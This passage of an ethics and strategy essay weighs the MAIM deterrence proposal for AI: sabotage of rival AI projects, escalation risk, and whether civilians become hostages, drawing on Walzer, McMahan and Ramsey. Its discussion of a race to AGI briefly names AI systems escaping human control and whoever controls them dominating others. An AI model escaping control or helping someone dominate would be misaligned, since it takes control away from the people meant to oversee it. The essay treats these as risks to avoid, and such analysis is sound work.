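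These results are better evidence of what makes people attack than of what happens afterward, because players in a game do not have families in the cities at risk. The finding about beliefs is more trustworthy because several methods support it. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also finds that the danger of attack depends on what leaders believe about AI. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, notes in discussing the paper that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. This is a problem for MAIM, because its threats work only on leaders who take superintelligence seriously, and those are the leaders most likely to strike early.

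They might also strike by mistake. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, but did not do so. Biddle (2026) recounts the episode from CNN's reporting in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* and thinks it could have led to nuclear war.

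That outcome was probably a long way off, since even a violent boarding would have left both governments several chances to stop. The incident is relevant because officials thought they had evidence of a forbidden program and moved toward force before checking it. A state enforcing MAIM would often rely on this kind of evidence, and the signs of an intelligence recursion are much harder to confirm than a ship's cargo.

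### How far these cases can be stretched

No nuclear power has attacked another over AI. The nearest cases are the two conflicts in which states have bombed data centers, but those states were already at war, so attacking one more kind of building added little to the risk of escalation. A first strike between the United States and China would start a war, and each would have to guess what the other meant by it. However, two countries at peace have more to lose by fighting, including their trade with each other, and may have more reason to stop.

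Governments also choose whom to attack. Every state that bombed another's nuclear program picked a target without nuclear weapons, and in 1969 Moscow threatened a small arsenal but did not attack it. The record may make attacks look safer than they are, since leaders tended to avoid the ones they thought most dangerous. But it could make sabotage look riskier than it is, because it probably omits covert operations that succeeded without the victim noticing.

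Even a clean record of restraint would be weak evidence about a rare disaster. Four attacks described here struck the soil of nuclear powers, one by India, one by Pakistan, and two by Ukraine (on the bombers and on Yandex). None led to nuclear use. If each had carried an independent 20 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 41 percent chance that none led to it (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If the chance had been 2 percent each, that figure would have been about 92 percent. In the earlier worked example, the difference between a 2 percent and a 20 percent risk decided whether a threat of sabotage worked.

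Ukraine's many other attacks on Russian territory since 2022 make a high figure much less plausible for that war. They do little to narrow the estimate for the United States and China, whose leaders have no comparable experience of each other. A racing state would also have a stronger motive to escalate than any government in the table. Iran lost centrifuges that it could rebuild, and Russia lost servers in an industry where it was already behind. A government that thought it was months from superintelligence might see an attack as the loss of its only chance to win, or it might hurry to finish before the next attack.

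## Would civilians be hostages again?

Most of the attacks on strategic sites since 1981 killed civilians or cut off services they used. That does not show those civilians were hostages, because an attack on an AI project can involve civilian harm in three ways.

A threat may work through harm to civilians. If a government threatens to black out a city until its rival shuts down an AI project, the threat depends on the residents' suffering. The harm may instead be a side effect. A missile aimed at a data center may kill the workers inside, but it would serve the attacker just as well if the building were empty. Or an attack may hurt nobody and still raise the risk of a war that would kill millions, as a cyberattack on a training run could if the dispute it started escalated.

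People are hostages, in the sense used so far, only if a government uses their suffering as a means. But a side effect or a risk can become a means when a government comes to depend on it.

### Intended and foreseen deaths

The traditional rules of war judge these cases differently. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes two of these rules in *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985). The criterion of discrimination forbids intentionally killing noncombatants, and the criterion of proportionality forbids force whose likely harm outweighs the good it aims at. A state may therefore cause some civilian deaths as a side effect, but it may never kill civilians as a means to its goal. McMahan counts the risk of escalation under proportionality, so an attack that kills nobody can still be wrong if it is too likely to lead to something terrible.

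McMahan admits that there is no agreed test for telling intended deaths from foreseen ones. His example is an army that uses short-range nuclear weapons on a European battlefield and kills civilians living nearby. Some writers say the army did not intend those deaths, because it would have achieved its aims just as well if no civilians had been there. Others say that an army that chooses such a weapon intends all of its predictable effects.

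The miracle test is useful, but it can give different answers for an attack and for the threat of it. An attack on a missile base succeeds whether or not anyone lives downwind, but the threat to attack the base may frighten an enemy mainly because millions of people live downwind.

### Ramsey's proposal and Walzer's reply

The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey tried to base a nuclear deterrent on this difference. Michael Walzer sets out Ramsey's argument at length before rejecting it in "Nuclear Deterrence", a chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977).

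Ramsey condemned threats to destroy cities, comparing them to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to every car's front bumper. Drivers would be extremely careful, but the system would still be wrong because it would use innocent people as a mere means of controlling the drivers. He proposed that a state threaten only legitimate targets, such as nuclear installations, military bases and isolated economic sites. A full-scale war against those targets would incidentally kill so many civilians that the prospect would deter an aggressor. Nobody would intend to murder the civilians, because nobody would aim at them.

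Walzer replied that incidental deaths will deter an aggressor only if they are far out of proportion to the value of the targets. Ramsey answered by weighing the threat against world peace, which is worth much more than a missile base. Walzer thought this might be right, but that it removes any limit on the number of deaths a state may threaten, as long as the state doesn't aim at the victims. He also objected that Ramsey's strategy needs the deaths, since attacks on military targets would play no part in it if they had only minor effects on civilians. Anyone who designs such a strategy is responsible for the effects it relies on, so those effects can no longer be called collateral.

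Ramsey also argued, as a fallback, that because nuclear weapons can destroy either forces or cities, an enemy can never be certain that its cities will survive, however sincerely a government promises to spare them. On this view, the weapons deter by existing, without anyone making a threat.

MAIM's last rung is very close to the unspoken threat that Ramsey defended. Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose bombing a city, but a racing state can work out where existing escalation ladders lead. Walzer replied to Ramsey that people are "responsible for the threats they live by" even when they don't say them aloud. If the last rung is on the ladder because it frightens governments, leaving out the word "nuclear" makes no moral difference.

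Walzer's objection has less force against the lower rungs of the ladder. Ramsey's attacks could deter only through the civilian deaths they would cause, whereas a maiming attack damages the project that the threatening state fears, so the threat might work even if it put no civilians in danger. In the earlier worked example, it works without that danger when sabotage makes the project very likely to fail. When sabotage is weaker, the racing state stops partly because it fears for its cities, and the raised risk of war has become a means of deterring it.

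A supporter of MAIM could answer that the threatening state does not want this risk and is trying to reduce it. This differs from Schelling's method of rocking the boat, and it matters in judging the state's motives. But the danger to people in the cities is still part of what makes their government give in.

A state that deliberately relied on the risk also could not blame chance for the result. Walzer imagined a computer that automatically fired missiles in response to an attack on cities, so that nobody would decide to retaliate. He held that the people who designed or ordered the program would still be responsible, because they planned the killing.

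### Is an unharmed hostage wronged?

If deterrence works, the civilians it holds hostage go on with their lives. Walzer contrasted them with the civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains during the Franco-Prussian War to discourage saboteurs. The officers had to seize those people and put them in danger. Missiles can threaten people without confining them, and most of those people hardly notice. Walzer concluded that nobody can condemn deterrence for anything it does to its hostages.

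Walzer condemned nuclear deterrence for what it commits a government to do. He compared it to police preventing murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. Even if the threat worked so well that the police never killed anyone, the policy would be immoral because they would be ready to carry it out. He nevertheless accepted nuclear deterrence for the time being. A country without a deterrent could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed enemy, and he thought this permanent emergency might excuse an immoral threat. But he held that governments relying on the threat had a duty to look for other ways to keep the peace, and to take risks to find them.

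McMahan, who also opposed nuclear deterrence, thought critics paid too much attention to the intentions of those who run it. Some argued that deterrence was wrong because it corrupted these people. McMahan found this argument bizarre because it treated Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher as the victims. He thought deterrence already had some victims, including people psychologically harmed by the fear of war, although Walzer knew of no evidence of such harm. But McMahan thought the main victims were the people who would die if deterrence failed. On this view, a population is worse off if a policy makes a catastrophe more likely, even if the catastrophe never happens.

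The philosopher Steven Lee analyzed nuclear deterrence as a form of hostage-holding, since it threatens a population to control its government. *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence* (Lee 1985) describes a paradox that results. Threatening nuclear retaliation seems rational, but carrying out the threat would not be, and it is not normally rational to make a threat that would be irrational to carry out. Other paradoxes of deterrence have the same form. In the moral version, the threat seems right because it prevents a war, although carrying it out would be mass murder. *The moral problem*, a chapter of Lee's 1993 book *Morality, Prudence, and Nuclear Weapons*, describes nuclear weapons as creating a conflict within morality as well as between morality and self-interest.

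Lee's paradox mostly does not apply to MAIM's lower rungs, because a maiming attack removes a danger and so can be worth carrying out. The attack may also be morally acceptable if it harms few civilians. The paradox does apply to the last rung, where carrying out the threat would be disastrous for the state that made it and a crime against the people killed.

Gregory Kavka defended some threats of this kind in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He described situations in which an agent can probably prevent a terrible wrong only by intending to harm innocent people if the wrong occurs. The intention must be very likely to work, and both the wrong and the retaliation must involve very large harms. Kavka thought it could then be right to form this intention, though wrong to act on it, because forming it would probably prevent anyone from being hurt.

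Kavka's conditions are hard for MAIM to meet. The last rung must be necessary, so if sabotage alone would stop the racing state, his argument does not support threatening its people. The threat must also be very likely to succeed, and the record of nuclear coercion gives little reason to expect that. The argument supports the last rung best if a rival's superintelligence would be a catastrophe, cyberattacks could not prevent it, and the fear of war could. All three are possible, but MAIM's supporters hope that cyberattacks would be enough.

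In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), Anthony Kenny accepted that some uses of some nuclear weapons might be legitimate, but denied that this justified having an arsenal. For him, the crucial question was whether any use was both ethically justified and extensive enough to deter. Similarly, a few justifiable acts of sabotage do not justify the whole MAIM ladder unless those acts alone would be enough to deter a state.

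### From espionage to general war

The table applies these distinctions to each kind of hostile act on the ladder.

| Act | Harm to civilians from the act itself | Does the threat depend on civilians being exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Almost none | No |
| Covert sabotage | Usually none, though agents may coerce an employee | No, if the project would probably fail |
| Cyberattack on a data center | Lost services | No, if the project would probably fail |
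| Kinetic attack on a data center | Deaths among staff and neighbors, lost services | Not for the damage it does, but possibly for the fear of war |
| Attack on a power plant, by either method | Outages for everyone the plant serves | Depends on why the attacker chose the plant |
| Threat to non-AI assets | Depends on the asset | Often |
| General war | Deaths on a vast scale | Yes |

The lowest rungs hardly involve civilians. Extorting an insider, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a method of covert sabotage, would directly harm one person but would not threaten a population. A cyberattack on a data center that also handles hospital records or payments would do wider harm, but as a side effect, since a site that only trained AI models would suit the attacker's purpose better.

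A kinetic attack kills people more directly. In a war fought over data centers, most of the dead might be technicians, guards and nearby residents, though the attacker would not need their deaths. The larger moral change at this rung is the increased risk of war. McMahan thought that in almost every realistic case, a threat of limited nuclear use was believable because of the possibility of escalation. But a conventional attack on a data center would gain the attacker something even without escalation. How much the threat still relies on possible escalation depends on how much of the project the attack would destroy.

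The threats on the last rung work through harm itself. Hendrycks and colleagues put threats to non-AI assets on the same rung as a large-scale attack on many data centers. That attack might still be denial, if a government had spread a dangerous project across the sites. It might also be meant to wreck the economy until the government gave in, and the victims could not tell which.

Threatening a naval base is a form of punishment that doesn't necessarily threaten civilians. A threat to a port or a banking system works because ordinary people would lose food, wages or savings. Broad sanctions work partly by making civilians poorer, so under a strict reading of the definition they also hold a population hostage, as would the sanctions that some critics of MAIM want to use to enforce a treaty. It seems more sensible to treat hostage-holding as a matter of degree, and to worry most about threats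 to people's lives.

### Why power plants are the hard case

Two rungs of the paper's escalation ladder, cyberattacks and kinetic attacks, include power plants alongside data centers as possible targets. An attacker has reason to target power plants because a data center cannot train anything without electricity, but those plants may also supply homes, hospitals and water pumps.

If a power plant supplied only the data center, attacking it would be no different from attacking the data center itself. If it also supplied a city, the blackout there could be a side effect, because the attacker would have achieved its purpose even if the city had kept its power. But the attacker might also have chosen that plant because a blackout would frighten the government more than the loss of a training run. The same attack could therefore harm civilians incidentally or use them to pressure the government.

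The attacker's other options are some evidence of whether it meant to harm the city. If it could have stopped the project equally well by hitting the data center itself, or equipment that served nothing else, but chose the shared plant, the harm was probably part of the plan. If it could reach only the shared plant, the harm may have been incidental, though it could still be disproportionate. Governments rarely publish the options they rejected, so the racing state would have to guess. It would have strong reason to assume the harm was intended, and might retaliate against its rival's power supply.

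The ladder therefore has a weak point on its middle rungs. Two governments could agree that they were attacking only AI projects and still cut off power to each other's cities.

A racing state could exploit this by connecting its most important data center to a plant that a large city depends on, so that a rival could not cut the data center's power without blacking out the city. That would resemble the German officers' use of train passengers, except that the government would be endangering its own people. MAIM's supporters should want each large AI site to have its own power supply. Their paper recommends remote data centers but does not call for separate power, and a remote site on a shared grid would still have this problem.

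### Remote siting and "no cities"

Hendrycks and colleagues call the remote siting of data centers "city avoidance" because it is meant to keep cities from being hit. It would probably protect civilians better than the remote siting of missile silos did in the Cold War. A nuclear attack on a missile field would have spread radioactive fallout over distant towns, whereas a conventional missile that hits a data center in a desert kills the people in or near the building and leaves no fallout. Remote siting would also remove one reason to escalate, since a government faces less pressure for revenge after losing machines than after losing a neighborhood.

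Moving a data center a hundred miles would not protect the people who depend on it for services, or anyone from the war that might follow an attack. After an attack on a data center in Indiana, the people in most danger might live in Shanghai, if the United States retaliated, or in Chicago, if China then struck back.

McNamara's "no cities" policy of 1962 had the same limit, because it still relied on the threat to Soviet cities. Walzer recalls that Henry Kissinger, in the same period, compared limited nuclear war to war at sea, which is the best kind of war because nobody lives there. Walzer objected that Kissinger imagined fighting it in Europe, where people live.

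The countries where such a war would have been fought generally opposed the idea. Many Europeans preferred to risk general war in the hope of avoiding any war. Walzer added that nobody could count on the limits holding. If a bomb aimed at a base destroyed a city by accident, the other side would feel it had to destroy a city in return to keep its threats believable. By the mid-1960s the strategic debate had petered out, because it seemed that large, well-protected arsenals would deter a major war whatever the official strategy. McNamara himself came to judge American forces by "assured destruction," the share of Soviet people and industry they could destroy after a Soviet first strike.

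Elbridge Colby, who later became the Pentagon's policy chief, notes in *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options* that American interest in controlling escalation, and in forces that could strike more selectively, grew substantially during the Cold War. In 2013 the Obama administration declared that all plans for nuclear weapons must follow the law of armed conflict, which forbids targeting civilians as such. American policy now resembles Ramsey's proposal, because the United States does not officially aim at cities but its rivals still have to fear for theirs.

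"No cities" therefore changed the order in which American planners meant to attack targets, but civilians remained hostages. They probably would under city avoidance too. City avoidance would protect them more reliably than McNamara's policy, because a president can change a target list in an hour but cannot move a data center. However, it would protect them only from the attack on the data center.

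Walzer suggested that flexible response, the policy of matching each reply to the size of the attack, may have strengthened the threat to cities by making it possible to escalate to attacking them in "easy" stages. MAIM's ladder, which begins with espionage and ends with existing military escalation, offers similar stages. He thought the superpowers had never started up such a ladder because of what lay at the top. If he was right, the last rung protects civilians by discouraging governments from using the lower rungs, but this would also make the lower rungs less useful for stopping an AI project.

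### The claim that MAIM adds no hostages

Defenders of MAIM make their best case when they accept much of this. Under MAD, the populations of the nuclear powers are already hostages, and they would remain so even if nobody ever threatened a data center. MAIM requires no new warheads and puts no new cities within range.

MAIM might also reduce the danger to those cities. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence and had no plan for sabotage might consider a preventive nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed such attacks on the Soviet Union before it could become a nuclear threat. A state with an effective cyberattack available has less reason to consider one.

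MAIM could even preserve the conditions that make MAD fairly stable. A government that could use superintelligence to disarm its rival would have little to fear from threatening the rival's people. On this argument, each population is protected because both are vulnerable, and sabotaging a rival's AI projects keeps both vulnerable.

The defense is right about the number of hostages, but critics can reply that hostages are in more danger when nuclear powers have more reasons to confront each other, and that MAIM adds one. At present, an American company can finish a training run without bringing the two countries closer to war. Under MAIM, finishing that run might cross a red line, and the threatening state would have to act or lose credibility. This could also happen often, because companies train new models every few months, whereas territorial crises between nuclear powers are much rarer.

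Supporters such as Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would confront each other over superintelligence anyway, and that a known escalation ladder makes the confrontation less dangerous. This is plausible for projects that would frighten a rival even if no one had proposed MAIM. It is less plausible for borderline projects, because a government that had announced a red line might feel bound to respond to one it would otherwise have only watched.

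The danger also reaches people whom neither side is trying to influence. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), an essay on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website, notes that a nuclear war could harm or kill billions of people well beyond the countries fighting it. A farmer in Brazil could die in a nuclear war between the United States and China even though he isn't a hostage, since threatening him would not sway either government. If the war started, remote data centers and an agreement between the two governments to spare each other's cities in the early stages would do little to protect him.

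### Civilians in a race that nobody deters

The comparison so far assumes that civilians would otherwise face only the ordinary dangers of MAD, but they might face others if no state deterred its rivals from racing. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race makes several catastrophes more likely, defining a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 million people or does comparable moral harm. AI systems might escape human control, or whoever controlled them might use them to dominate everyone else. Rapid changes might accumulate until societies could no longer cope, and a state losing the race might start a preventive war.

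The paper describes three further ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, and an AI race leaves less time to prevent them. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do serious damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim used force to stop them. A state that merely suspected a rival could locate its warheads and submarines might put its nuclear forces on a more dangerous level of alert. Military staffs that relied on AI might make decisions too fast to correct mistakes, and the resulting wars could include nuclear attacks on cities.

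If a government raced carelessly and people died, their deaths would be a side effect, or the result of a risk that somebody accepted, so those people would not be hostages. That distinction is little comfort to McMahan's potential victims, and a population could be safer as hostages under a deterrent that works than as bystanders to a race.

Whether it would be safer depends on how dangerous the race is. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their AI. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set on the risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere.

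A simple calculation, with invented numbers, compares the dangers. Let r be the chance that an unhindered race ends in a catastrophe as bad for civilians as general war. Let s be the chance that the threat of sabotage persuades the racing state to stop, in which case assume that there is no danger at all. If the threat fails, an attack follows. It leads to general war with probability q, and if it does not, it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by a fraction d. Threatening sabotage is safer for civilians than letting the race continue when

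(1 − s) × (q + (1 − q)(1 − d)r) < r

The table takes d as one half and shows how often the threat must succeed.

| Chance that the race ends in catastrophe (r) | If an attack carries a 2% risk of general war | If an attack carries a 20% risk of general war |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than 60% of the time | More than 95% of the time |
| 10% | Safer even if it never succeeds | More than 58% of the time |
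| 50% | Safer even if it never succeeds | Safer even if it never succeeds |

Much of the disagreement about endangering civilians comes from disagreement about how dangerous the AI race is. Someone who thinks the race carries a 1 percent risk should hesitate to endanger cities to stop it. But if they agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that an unrestrained intelligence recursion would probably end in a loss of control, they should accept quite dangerous sabotage, even without expecting it to deter anyone.

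The calculation favors MAIM in two ways. It leaves out the danger that would remain after a successful threat, when the rivals would still have their data centers and their suspicions. It also counts the risk of war from sabotage only once, though an attack that merely delays a project may have to be repeated. At a 20 percent risk each time, three attacks would bring the total risk to about 49 percent. Taking a 20 percent risk once could be worthwhile if governments used the delay to negotiate, but repeated attacks would soon endanger civilians almost as much as the most dangerous race in the table.
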